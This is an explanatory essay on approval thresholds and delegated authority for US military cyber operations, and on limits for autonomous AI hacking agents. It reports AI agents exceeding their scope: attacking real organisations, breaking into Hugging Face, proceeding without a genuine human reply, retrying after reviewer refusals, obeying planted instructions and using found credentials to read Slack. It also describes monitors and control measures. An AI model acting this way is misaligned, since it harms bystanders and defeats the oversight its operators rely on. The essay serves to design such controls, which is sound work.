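The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the Secretary of Defense to report a "sensitive military cyber operation" to Congress within 48 hours. To qualify, an operation must be intended to affect a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not openly fighting. It must also have a "medium or high" estimate for at least one of several factors, including collateral effects, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation and unwanted detection. The Secretary can add other operations to this category. This threshold determines which operations are reported to Congress afterwards, but the same descriptive grades could be used to decide who approves them.

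Thresholds described in words can cover things that nobody can sensibly count, such as a foreign government's anger. But the section doesn't define "medium", so an officer who wants to avoid attention can call the risk low. A numerical threshold is harder to argue with and easier to build into software, but it may give a false impression of precision, especially if it counts expected deaths. Planners can draw a bomb's blast radius on a map, whereas a cyber operation against a hospital's power supply may kill nobody or dozens of people, depending on whether the backup generator starts.

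A good threshold for cyber operations should set numerical limits on what the agency can count in advance, such as machines, owners and hours of disruption. It can describe the kind of target and the likely foreign reaction in words. For instance, a team leader might approve an operation that affects up to five machines, all belonging to the same criminal group, for up to an hour. An operation that involves a hospital or is likely to anger another government would need higher approval, even if it affected only one machine.

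### Intended or likely effects

An approval threshold based on intended effects is easy to apply because the planner only has to state the intention, but it does not cover accidental damage. A team that wipes a criminal group's server may intend no harm to a dentist whose appointment book is stored on it. Intention is even less useful when an autonomous agent chooses the steps, because the team may never have considered the step that causes the damage.

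Under PPD-20, an operation generally needed the President's approval if it was "intended or likely" to have effects inside the United States. The words "or likely" meant that an agency could not avoid approval by saying it had aimed at something else.

A test based on likelihood, like the one in the August 2026 memorandum's ban on Critical Outcomes, can miss a terrible but unlikely outcome. An agency can reduce this problem by lowering the likelihood needed to trigger higher approval as the potential harm gets worse. It might require higher approval for an operation with an even chance of crashing a criminal's server, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone should also be enough.

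The wording of a test also matters when nobody knows the risk. PPD-20 required routine responses to persistent attacks to be "not reasonably likely" to have significant consequences, and emergency action without the President's prior approval to be "reasonably likely not to" have them. An officer who knows almost nothing about the target might argue that the first test is met because there is no evidence of danger, but the second requires some evidence of safety. An agent working on an unfamiliar network should have to meet the second test, and ask for approval if it can't.

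### A cumulative threshold for agents

The risks of an agent's actions add up, even if each action falls below the threshold. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, such as trying a password or changing a setting, and each has a 0.1% chance of harming a third party. If the chances are independent, the chance that none of the actions causes harm is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one harm is therefore about 63%:

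1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.63

Someone who took only ten of these actions would have about a 1% chance of harming a bystander. An approver who reviewed the agent's actions one at a time might reasonably approve them all without ever deciding to accept a 63% chance of that harm.

The approver should limit the risk of harm for the whole operation, then use that limit to work out how many actions the agent can take or how risky each can be. If a 5% chance of harm is acceptable and each action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing harm, the agent can take 51 actions before it has to stop and ask. If it needs 1,000 actions, each must have no more than about a 1-in-20,000 chance of causing harm.

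In practice, the chances that individual actions cause harm are rarely independent. If an agent has misread the list of permitted addresses, it may repeat the mistake all night. The operation is then more likely to harm either nobody or many people, although the average rate of harmful actions is still one in 1,000. Adding the individual chances together is a simple precaution, because the total can be higher than the real chance of at least one harm but never lower.

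Nobody is likely to know accurately how often each action will go wrong, but it is often easier to measure how many complete runs do. In AISI's July incident, agents acted against real people or organisations in about 8% of runs. At that rate, ten more independent runs would have about a 57% chance of at least one such incident. The rate comes from a single exercise, so an agency shouldn't assume, without testing, that its own agents would do better or worse.

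The limit should apply jointly to all agents working towards the same goal. Otherwise a team could reset the count by starting another agent. The limit should also cover the agents' total effect, including how many machines they have entered and how many people own those machines.

The Israeli military briefly had a cumulative limit on how many civilians its strikes in Gaza could endanger. An order of 8 October 2023 set the limit at 500 a day, but the military removed it two days later, Ynet reports. Military sources said the limit was a precaution to restrict the number of strikes. Schmitt, whose factors for judging force also appear in the *Tallinn Manual*, warned that officers might have interpreted it as a quota. The military says its methods have consistently followed the law.

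An agent might make the same mistake if its instructions present the limit as an allowance to use up. It is safer to have separate software keep the count and stop the agent at the limit. The team running the operation should not be able to raise the limit then, because the agent stops so that someone else can reconsider.

### Splitting and optimistic estimates

Teams can split a cyber operation into smaller requests to avoid a higher approval, as they can with a large purchase. One request might change the administrator's password on a criminal group's server, a second might disconnect the server's backup, and a third might delete the live files. Together they could destroy the data permanently, even though the first two are fairly easy to reverse and the third looks reversible to an approver who assumes the backup is still available.

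Several packages for the same target within a few days are a sign of splitting, particularly if the same person wrote them. So is a package that would achieve nothing useful by itself. A team may also keep renewing a one-day approval because a week-long one would have needed a more senior signature.

An operation may be split for honest reasons. It is often sensible to approve surveillance first and decide on effects once the results are in. An agent may also split an operation without anyone intending it, because it normally works by dividing a goal into small steps. Each package should therefore list earlier and planned operations against the same target, and the approver should apply the threshold to their combined effect.

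Optimistic estimates are harder to detect because they may be sincere. In March 2017 a US air strike in Mosul, aimed at two snipers, set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building and killed more than 100 civilians. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike had not known about the civilians and would not have approved it if he had. The New York Times later obtained the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that the air war had often relied on deeply flawed intelligence.

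If an agency doesn't know who else uses a server, it should treat the operation as above the threshold until it finds out, because having no information about bystanders doesn't mean there are none.

A threshold also tempts planners to aim just below it. In January 2003, about 300 targets in Iraq were above the limit of 30 expected deaths. The Air Force cut the number of targets above it to about 25 by changing the bombs' angles, fuses and weights, Garlasco told Salon. If those changes made the strikes safer, the threshold worked as intended. A lower estimate for an unchanged plan would be much more worrying.

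An approver should be suspicious if many estimates of harm fall just under the threshold for higher approval, or if a team revises its estimates only downwards. An estimate is also suspect if it gives a single figure with no range, or if the person who most wants the operation wrote it. The agency should keep the first estimate with the final one and ask someone outside the team to check both. After the operation, it should compare them with what happened, and lower the threshold for any team that repeatedly underestimates the harm.

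## How authority is passed down a military chain of command

If the President had to approve every military cyber operation, many would start too late to be useful. The holder of a decision right can instead issue a delegation, a written grant that lets a subordinate exercise the right within limits. In the US armed forces, the authority for one operation may pass through several offices before it reaches the operators who carry it out. Each office can narrow the authority before passing it on, but can't expand it.

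### From the President to the operating team

By law, the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the head of a combatant command, which for most cyber operations is US Cyber Command. Its commander gives the operation to a subordinate headquarters or task force, which directs the teams. Cyber Command's operational arm has about 6,200 people in 135 teams, according to a May 2026 War on the Rocks article by a cyber operator with 20 years' experience.

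Some senior officials can shape operations but cannot order them. For example, the assistant secretary for cyber policy supervises the Pentagon's cyber policy and the readiness of its cyber forces. Katherine Sutton, who holds the post, told Congress that it carries no control over matters that belong to the operational chain of command (*Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, 2026). If her office asked a team to disable a server, the team would still need an order from its own commander.

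The published orders for Operation Glowing Symphony show the chain at work. Cyber Command ran this operation from November 2016 to stop the Islamic State from using the internet to spread propaganda. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, put the declassified documents in order:

| Date | Document | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2016 | Mission analysis | Gave the commander's intent and a general concept |
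| 5 May 2016, amended in June | Task order | Created a task force, Ares, to attack Islamic State networks |
| 12 September 2016 | Concept of operations | Set objectives, intended effects and measures of success |
| 7 November 2016 | Checklist | Set the schedule for notifications and updates |
| 8 November 2016 | Amendment to Strategic Command's standing order | Authorised the operation |
| 9 November 2016 | Cyber Command's operation order | Turned the concept into tasks for particular units |
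| 10 December 2016 | General message | Told other military and intelligence bodies that the operation existed |
| 1 July 2017 | General message | Extended the operation |

Strategic Command appears in the chain because Cyber Command was still subordinate to it in 2016. The head of Army Cyber Command, Lt. Gen. Paul Nakasone, led the task force.

Ares existed for six months before anyone authorised the operation. As Martelle explains, creating a task force does not in itself authorise it to act. Similarly, a ship's captain who receives a new offensive cyber tool will still need authority to use it. The Navy wants such tools for forward-deployed forces to use from ships, partly because fleet commanders have had to wait for remote support from central teams, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Seeks Edge Offensive Cyber Capabilities from Industry*.

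US joint doctrine treats effects in cyberspace as fire support, like artillery, and the planners of Operation Glowing Symphony, which targeted the Islamic State, coordinated them in much the same way. This helps officers who already know how to clear an air strike. It is less helpful for deciding which governments to consult, because the location of the Islamic State's videos was less obvious than that of its artillery, and they might be on a rented server in an allied country.

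### What a delegation contains

Suppose the Secretary of Defense wants Cyber Command to disrupt the servers that a hostile intelligence service uses to attack American power companies. The delegation might look like this:

| Part | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Stop this service's attacks on US power companies | The command uses the authority in an unrelated dispute |
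| Targets | Servers the service controls, in listed countries | A team attacks a bystander's server or offends an ally |
| Permitted effects | Disconnecting servers or locking the service out; no destruction of data | A team wipes a server that it only needed to disconnect |
| Duration | 30 days, renewable only by the Secretary | The authority outlives the threat |
| Coordination | Consult the State Department and intelligence agencies first; report every six hours | The operation exposes another agency's source |
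| Passing it on | To one named task force commander and no further | Nobody is sure who made the decision |
| Withdrawal | On the Secretary's order, which every team must acknowledge | A team carries on because it missed the message |

Glowing Symphony had most of these parts, although the government has blacked out much of the detail. The first approved period for strikes was 30 days, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*. The checklist required the task force to update Cyber Command every six hours, with exceptions for internal disagreements, changes to the mission and calls from elsewhere in the military to stop, which it presumably had to report at once.

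People drafting a delegation can easily forget to say whether the recipient may delegate the authority further. If the document doesn't say, the safer reading is that the recipient may not. Under US joint doctrine, commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for accomplishing the mission, so they have good reason to ask how their subordinates are using that authority.

A superior can normally withdraw a delegation at any time, but the withdrawal works only once the teams know about it. An expiry date is more reliable because the authority ends without anyone sending a message.

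### Directive 20 and the servers in allied countries

From 2012 to 2018, the main policy on approval was Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20). Only the President could approve operations with "significant consequences", and the directive also required consensus among departments that included Defense and State (Lin, 2022, *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*). If a department disagreed, it could "non-concur", and more senior officials then had to settle the matter, if necessary in the Principals Committee, a cabinet-level meeting of the National Security Council.

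Glowing Symphony strained this process. The orders that set up Ares placed no geographical limit on pursuing Islamic State networks, and some of the group's material was on servers in other countries, including US allies. Martelle cites reporting by Ellen Nakashima of The Washington Post that this created political problems for policymakers.

A government in this position has three main choices: act without telling the ally, tell the ally first and risk a leak or a refusal, or ask the ally to deal with the server itself. Cyber Command seems to have considered the third, since HSToday reported that it proposed passing some targets to coalition partners. A notification plan dated 4 November 2016 lists contacts for Israel and the Netherlands, but the US government has redacted almost everything else, so their role is unclear.

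Cyber Command complained about the delay. According to CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains*, one briefing said that the command could not carry out part of the operation as designed because negotiating other agencies' objections took too long. Another called target vetting "lengthy and difficult", and a third document described deconfliction procedures as "too immature to execute".

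Defense Department policy was also an obstacle. In its assessment after 120 days, Cyber Command said its ability to challenge the Islamic State would remain limited unless the Secretary of Defense's own office made significant policy changes, according to C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command’s biggest operation* (2020). Ash Carter, who was Secretary at the time of the assessment, wrote in 2017 that Cyber Command "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques" against the group. He also wrote that when it produced something useful, the intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use because they wanted to keep collecting information.

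These documents mostly give the side of Cyber Command, which had an obvious interest in faster approvals, but they also contain some support for caution. One heavily redacted briefing suggests that operators may have risked affecting critical infrastructure or revealing a hacking tool to the enemy, and advises against taking such risks unnecessarily in any later, more invasive operation.

Despite the delays, Cyber Command concluded that it had "successfully contested ISIL in the information domain", The Washington Times (2020) reported. Martelle cites research by Audrey Alexander which found that English-language extremist activity on Twitter also fell markedly from November 2016 and did not recover in the following months. But that activity had been declining since February, so Glowing Symphony may not account for the whole drop.

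### Memorandum 13 and its revision

In 2018 the Trump administration replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The text is classified, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the President to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for "time-sensitive" military operations in cyberspace. The defence act passed in 2018 also strengthened the military's statutory authority.

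NSPM-13 let the Secretary decide both whether to approve an operation and how to coordinate it. Lin cites a member of the Joint Staff who said that anyone with delegated authority could make both decisions, which would otherwise have gone to the National Security Council. Lin also quotes a Washington Post report that the Pentagon could override a State Department objection without explaining why and without the White House knowing.

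Sean Plankey, who worked on cyber policy in the Trump White House, disputes that the memorandum let the Pentagon act unilaterally and says it contained checks and balances. Plankey and the Post may both be right. The President chose which missions to delegate and kept some decisions, but the Secretary could make the final decision within a delegated mission.

The Biden administration began reviewing the policy in 2022. Much of the argument was about third-party notifications, or whether and how to tell a country that the United States plans to enter systems there to disrupt someone else. For example, a Russian group might be using a server in a country without its government's knowledge. In May 2022, officials agreed to give the State Department more influence over these notifications, according to CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*.

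The argument continued until November, and the Pentagon kept most of its powers. Under the revised policy, the Pentagon had to send the White House details of its plans well in advance, and other agencies could challenge an operation through a "documented dispute resolution process", according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. The revision was then awaiting President Biden's review and signature. The government has not published it.

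| | PPD-20 (2012) | NSPM-13 (2018) | Revision (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The President if significant consequences are likely; otherwise departments seek consensus | The Secretary within a delegation; the President for reserved matters | Largely as in 2018 |
| If the State Department objects | More senior officials settle it | The Pentagon could reportedly override it without explanation | The Pentagon explains its reasons; a documented process handles disputes |
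| What the White House learns | It takes part in the review | A briefing at the outset | Details of plans well in advance |
| Third countries | Their consent is generally required if effects are expected there | The State Department could seldom inform them | The State Department has more say over notification |

A documented process is clearly better than overriding an objection silently. It takes the Pentagon little time if the objection is weak, and if the operation later goes wrong, there is a record of who gave the warning and who rejected it.

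### What governs now

The revised NSPM-13 is probably still the main policy on delegation. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Katherine Sutton traced the Pentagon's present position to 2018, when it gained authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity. Later documents have changed the priorities more visibly than the approvals.

One example is a memorandum of 22 September 2026 from Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War. He told Cyber Command to help counter foreign cyber threats to US elections in coordination with the Department of Homeland Security. The command was to use its "existing authorities", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections*. An officer who wanted to attack a foreign server for this purpose would therefore need authority from a source other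 than the memorandum.

The White House published a national cyber strategy in March 2026 that favours more offensive operations. Much of its implementation plan is classified, according to CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* Just Security reported that further executive orders were expected, including on offensive operations, and one could change the approval rules.

The Pentagon has been preparing its own strategy. Sutton told Congress in April that its aim was to build "the most capable, lethal, and agile cyber force in the world". On 2 September, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* said that the strategy would probably focus on combining cyber operations with other kinds of warfare, gaining an advantage over adversaries and reorganising the force. A contractor's job advertisement mentioned an action plan with about nine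 initiatives and 34 lines of effort. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the strategy since.

A team needs an order that traces back to someone with the right to approve the operation before it may act, even if a published strategy calls for giving commanders more cyber options.

### Did delegation speed things up?

Officials say that approvals became much quicker after 2018, but the government has not published approval times for either period. Glowing Symphony gives a rough idea of the earlier pace. Its authorisation came eight weeks after the concept of operations and about seven months after the mission analysis. Planners needed some of that time to choose targets and prepare tools, so not all of it was spent waiting for approval.

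The figures for how many operations took place are little better. One official said in 2019 that he could count Cyber Command's offensive operations over roughly the previous decade on "less than two fingers", C4ISRNET reported. A member of Congress said the Pentagon had gone five years without conducting one. After the change, Nakasone, by then head of Cyber Command, told Congress in 2021 that the command had run more than two dozen operations, including defensive missions, to protect the 2020 election.

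These numbers suggest an increase but can't measure it. Glowing Symphony involved many targets and lasted for months, yet it might count as one operation. Counting each server separately would give a very different total.

Even if the increase was large, NSPM-13 may not have caused all of it. In 2018 Cyber Command also became a full combatant command, finished building its original teams and gained clearer legal backing. Russian interference in the 2016 election had given politicians a reason to approve more operations. Sutton herself credits the force's growth and operational experience as well as the 2018 authorities.

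Evidence also suggests that approval is no longer the main limit, if it ever was. A commander with broad delegated authority still can't use a team that is busy elsewhere. Sutton said in September 2026 that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* similarly doubts whether Cyber Command can support a war and expand its separate campaigns at the same time.

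### Speed, control and intensity

Another reason cyber operations are often slow, the researcher Lennart Maschmeyer argues, is that speed, control and intensity work against each other. An operator who hurries may hit the wrong system. Careful testing gives more control but takes time, and a more powerful effect needs more preparation and is harder to contain. As War on the Rocks summarises the argument, an organisation can have any two of the three.

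If this is right, delegation can shorten only the wait for a decision. Suppose a team needs 60 days to get into a network and test its tools, and approval takes another two. Even instant approval would reduce the total by only about 3%.

The cyber operator writing in War on the Rocks accepts that Maschmeyer's trade-off describes how Cyber Command has worked, but attributes it to how the command is organised. The article begins with a call about a kidnapped American aid worker. Special operations forces needed her location within 30 minutes, before her captors moved her. Cyber Command could seldom work that fast because it had inherited the National Security Agency's habit of planning over months and years, so military leaders learned not to ask for its help in a crisis.

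The operator says that most of the force can use only tools that others have built, so an operation stalls when the tool doesn't fit the target. A few dozen people can build and adapt tools as they go, and only they can consistently combine speed, control and intensity. The operator would turn their methods into tools and AI agents that others can use, and would also delegate authority further down the chain of command.

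This is persuasive for the kidnapping, where finding a phone quickly might not damage anything. It is less persuasive for disabling a power station, because skilled people can work faster but still need to find out what else is connected to the system. Maschmeyer also developed his argument largely from Russian operations against Ukraine, so the way the United States organises its force can't be the whole explanation.

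AI agents could make approval delays matter more. If an agent takes over a network in about 15 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra typically did in AISI's simulation, a two-day approval would be the longest part of the operation. Commanders would then have a much better case for deciding in advance. The human in the loop on the Army's agent teams might also face a lot of pressure to keep up.

### The argument over case-by-case review

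Gary Corn, a former general counsel of Cyber Command, says that requiring the National Security Council to decide case by case undermines the purpose of delegation. A commander who needs White House approval for each operation has, in effect, been authorized only to plan. Nakasone warned Congress in 2022 that significant changes to NSPM-13 could affect the command's work. Mark Montgomery, who helped write the 2018 legislation, feared that the government would not discover it had overcorrected until an operation failed.

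Supporters of delegation can also cite delays under the earlier process. John Bolton, the national security adviser when NSPM-13 came in, described that process as "frozen solid", although he partly blamed the Pentagon for resisting oversight from anyone. James Lewis of CSIS said the State Department had taken a long time to agree to joint operations. In 2022 an unnamed source told CyberScoop that quick action against Russian operations in Ukraine had shown the value of flexibility.

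Diplomats and former White House officials worry more about what happens outside the target network. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, notes that a country may regard an operation on its territory as a violation of its sovereignty. Other states may also claim the right to do whatever the United States does. Daniel wants broader and more senior review as the diplomatic risk or the damage increases.

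Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council said that many allies feared being dragged into a conflict because Cyber Command had used systems in their countries. This could also slow the command down eventually, because the United States needs its allies for access, coordination and deconfliction, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. An ally that learns of an operation from the news may be less willing to help with the next one.

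The two sides are closer than they sound. Corn objects to building case-by-case decisions into the process, not to third-party notifications themselves. Lin wants a clear public list of the few kinds of operation that need the President's approval. He thinks it is a mistake to see the only options as White House approval for everything or leaving everything to the Pentagon. His colleague Jacquelyn Schneider is less worried about escalation, but also wants clarity about what the Pentagon may do with its delegated authority.

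Departments could settle most of their disagreements when they write the delegation. The State Department could sort countries into those where Cyber Command may act freely, those it must notify, and those where it needs consent. The command could then act quickly in the first group without asking again, and diplomats would have to review individual operations only where an ally's reaction mattered. The list would need regular updates because servers can move to another country overnight and governments' sympathies can change just as quickly.

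### Nuclear weapons in the Eisenhower years

In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved advance instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him. Without these instructions, commanders would have had no lawful way to respond if a surprise attack had killed the President or cut off communications. Lin mentions one such delegation, which for some years allowed the commander of North American air defence to use nuclear weapons against Soviet bombers attacking the United States.

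These delegations could remain in force after the president who judged them necessary had left office. President Kennedy inherited them in 1961, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, soon warned him that a commander who couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war. Any cyber delegation should therefore end, or at least come up for review, when a new president takes office.

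Lin writes that most people today think it is a bad idea to delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons, because the first use could lead to many more. He doesn't think the same rule should apply to cyber operations, since most have small effects that the attacker can largely control, and requiring the President to approve them all would make little sense.

Eisenhower would soon have learned if a commander had used delegated nuclear authority, because a nuclear explosion is impossible to miss. But a president might never hear about a delegated cyber operation unless someone reported it. Cyber delegations can be broader than the nuclear ones were, but they need stricter reporting.

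Lin would require the President's explicit approval for any cyber operation that could reasonably be expected to affect an adversary's nuclear command and control. A team might cause such effects by accident, because a network that carries ordinary military communications may also carry nuclear orders. The adversary could mistake the network's sudden failure for the start of a nuclear attack. A delegation should expressly exclude these networks and require a team to stop if it finds it has entered one.

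## What an agent may do without asking

A commander with delegated authority for an operation, a police officer with a warrant, or a company testing its own network still has to decide how much of that authority an agent can use on its own. A human operator ordered to disrupt a group's servers will usually call someone before doing anything unusual, but an agent may take many unusual actions before anyone checks what it is doing.

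### Four arrangements

People can share the decisions with an agent in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What the approver knows | Speed | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The exact step, but little about where it leads | No faster than the reviewer | A tired reviewer approves everything |
| Approval of each operation | The target and the plan, but not the steps | One wait, then the agent's full speed | The agent meets something the plan didn't mention |
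| Standing authorisation for a class of actions | The class, but no particular case | No wait | An action falls outside the class and nobody notices |
| Action unless a person objects in time | Whatever is in the notice, if the person reads it | A fixed delay each time | Nobody reads the notice |

Approving each action suits short operations with a few serious steps. Suppose a government agency sends an agent into the server that holds the manufacturer's stolen records. An officer who sees every command before it runs can stop the agent from deleting a folder. But the officer may approve a harmless-looking password change without realising it will lock out the hosting company.

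An agent that asks for permission also has to wait for the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated cyber challenges given by AISI, the model often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had identified the replies as automated. A request for permission provides little protection unless separate software blocks the action until a person answers.

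Under warrants and ministerial authorisations, approval is usually given for each operation. The approver can weigh the target, the method and the likely harm together, which is difficult when approving one command at a time. However, the operations package describes the server as the planners understood it when they wrote the package. If the agent then finds something unexpected, such as a dentist's appointment book, the plan may not help, so the approval should list the discoveries that require the agent to refer the operation back to a person.

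A standing authorisation works best when the cases are alike and mistakes are easy to undo, as when an agent disconnects an office computer from the company's own network. It is harder to use for attacks. If the authorisation covers "any server the criminal group controls", the agent has to decide who controls each server, which is often the hardest question in the operation.

Letting an agent act unless a person objects is also reasonable on one's own network. The manufacturer's night-shift analyst already works this way, and may disconnect the production line if the plant manager doesn't answer within ten minutes. Waiting longer could let the intruder wreck the line, and the line belongs to the manufacturer. On someone else's server, a wrong action can hurt a bystander who never saw the notice and so can't object. The approver's silence is also ambiguous, because they may agree, be asleep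 or have lost the connection.

An agent in an offensive operation should treat silence as a refusal, except for steps that reduce the risk. For example, it could announce that it will remove its tools and leave the server in ten minutes unless someone tells it to stay.

Most operations will need three kinds of approval. An office approves the operation, a standing authorisation covers routine steps such as reading a file list, and a named person approves anything that deletes data or reaches a new machine.

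### The time that review takes

Reviewing 10,000 actions at two minutes each would take one person about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour working days. GPT-6.2 Astra's median takeover of AISI's simulated network lasted 15.4 hours. If an operation of that length involved 10,000 actions, 22 people would have to review without a break to keep up. Even at ten seconds an action, a single reviewer would need almost 28 hours.

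An operation could easily reach 10,000 actions. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) measured how well agents turn known software flaws into working attacks. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made about 375 model calls per task, over an average of 70 minutes. If each call led to one action, reviewing a single task at two minutes per action would take 12.5 hours, and 27 agents each doing one task in parallel would produce more than 10,000 actions.

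Sending one reviewer fewer actions is better than hiring 22 reviewers, because each of the 22 would see only a small part of the operation. If 1% of the 10,000 actions need approval, the reviewer has 100 decisions to make, which would take a little over three hours. The agency should pick that 1% by fixed rules, such as requiring approval for every deletion and every login to a new machine, because an agent that chooses for itself may leave out the actions that most need review.

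A second AI model can do some of the sorting. OpenAI's coding tool has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks actions that need extra permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later ran auto-review on records of that activity and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

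This result is encouraging, but agents don't always accept the reviewer's decision. In another OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating much the same action, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A reviewing model should be able to block an action or refer it to a person, but not to approve anything that the agency has reserved for a person.

Telling an agent when it must ask can also help, though how much depends on the model. OpenAI tested this on office tasks such as purchases and emails, with and without a written policy on when to get the user's confirmation. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These figures may not apply to hacking, which the test didn't cover.

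### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Air-defence crews have had to make similar choices for decades, because a missile can arrive before a person has time to think. The American Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it launches unless a person stops it. Some ships carry guns that fire at anything that meets preset criteria once the crew has switched them on, which is close to a standing authorisation.

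On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that they had a poorer picture of the airspace because the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived.

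A person approved that launch. The approval added little protection because almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the system that had made the mistake.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be ready but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched anyway.

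An officer who approves an agent's actions should have a source of information that doesn't depend on the agent, such as the hosting company's records or another agency's intelligence. The control screen should also show clearly whether the agent is waiting for approval or will act without it.

Friendly aircraft also vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a low error rate was likely to endanger a friendly crew. An agent on the internet has the same problem. Suppose it examines 1,000 machines, ten of which belong to the criminal group, and classifies 99% of the machines correctly. It will pick out about ten machines that belong to the group and about ten that belong to bystanders, so about half the machines it attacked would be the wrong ones.

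The comparison supports automatic defence more than automatic attacks, because a Patriot crew may die if it waits, while a team that wants to copy files from a criminal's server can usually wait until morning.

### Writing an agent's authorisation

An authorisation for an agent should be short enough for the approver to read properly and exact enough for software to enforce. For the server with the stolen records, it might look like this:

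| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Named systems | One server at a listed address, once an officer has confirmed that day that the group still rents it |
| Permitted actions | Log in, list files, and copy files from two named folders; nothing else |
| Expiry | 6 a.m. on Friday, or when the agent has copied the records if that is sooner |
| Limit on total actions | 400, counted across every agent working on the operation |
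| Return to a person | Files that belong to someone else; a route to another machine; any sign of a hospital or a government; three failures at the same step; lost contact with the supervisor |
| Proof of who issued it | The approving office's digital signature |

The approval should identify systems by address as well as name. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models broke into a real website during a test by the security firm Irregular. The test's fictional target happened to have the same name as the site, and a misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so someone should check who owns each one shortly before the operation starts.

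A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can think of everything an agent might try. The permitted list should still cover the obvious questions. Before AISI's July incident, the agents' instructions identified the networks they could attack and named several off-limits systems, but didn't specify how the agents could use the open internet. AISI thinks this may have contributed to the incident.

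The authorisation should allow one exception to the expiry time, a short, fixed period for the agent to remove its tools and its way in. An agent that simply stops at 6 a.m. may leave both behind. The limit on total actions comes from how much risk the approver has accepted for the whole operation.

An agent that repeatedly fails at a task should ask a person whether to keep trying, because a stuck agent is more likely to look for a way around its limits. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that its agents discussed on an improvised message board before and during the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were also more likely to join the discussion when they had been working on a task for longer.

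A digital signature proves who issued the authorisation. The approving office uses a secret key to produce a code for the document. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed a word. The software that controls the agent's access should do the checking, rather than the agent itself, because the agent reads text on other people's machines that may contain instructions. OpenAI tested whether its models would follow such instructions by placing improper ones on a simulated message board. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, GPT-6 Sol in 11%, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

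A valid signature shows only that someone used the approving office's key. The control software also needs a list of which offices can approve which operations, or a junior unit with a valid key could authorise an attack on a power station. Serious operations should need signatures from two offices, so that one stolen key is not enough to authorise them.

### Passwords and open doors

An agent that gets into a server will often find passwords there, or a connection to another machine that lets anyone in. These may allow the agent to go further, but they don't give it permission to do so. Only someone entitled to control access can consent, and an employee who leaves a password in a public file hasn't consented to anything. A government approval covers the next machine only if that machine is within its scope.

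In *Van Buren*, the defendant's department had given him his password, whereas nobody gave one to the agent. This difference weakens the argument, which a lawyer might make from the case's "gates-up-or-down" test, that a working password means the gate is up. US prosecutors brought a similar case in 2024, when they indicted Tim Burke, a freelance journalist, on the theory that he had used login details without authorisation to get unaired Fox News footage. His lawyers say the service had posted the details publicly, according to Laurie Voss's *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026).

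Even a password that its owner shares willingly may not give an agent enough permission. Voss, a software developer and not a lawyer, notes that the lower court in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated the user's permission and Amazon's permission as separate. The Ninth Circuit later decided the appeal on another ground.

Agents tend to use credentials they find. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications. It took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra received fewer warnings for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in this simulation, but more for searching for credentials. Xbow, a company whose agents test clients' security, forgot to switch on its guardrails during a lab test. Its agent stole credentials and used them to map the target's Slack workspace, according to Axios'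 *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

An agent that finds a password should tell a person and record where it found the password. It shouldn't test the password first, because that means logging in. The approver can make exceptions in advance, for instance by letting the agent use passwords found on the named server to open other accounts on that server.

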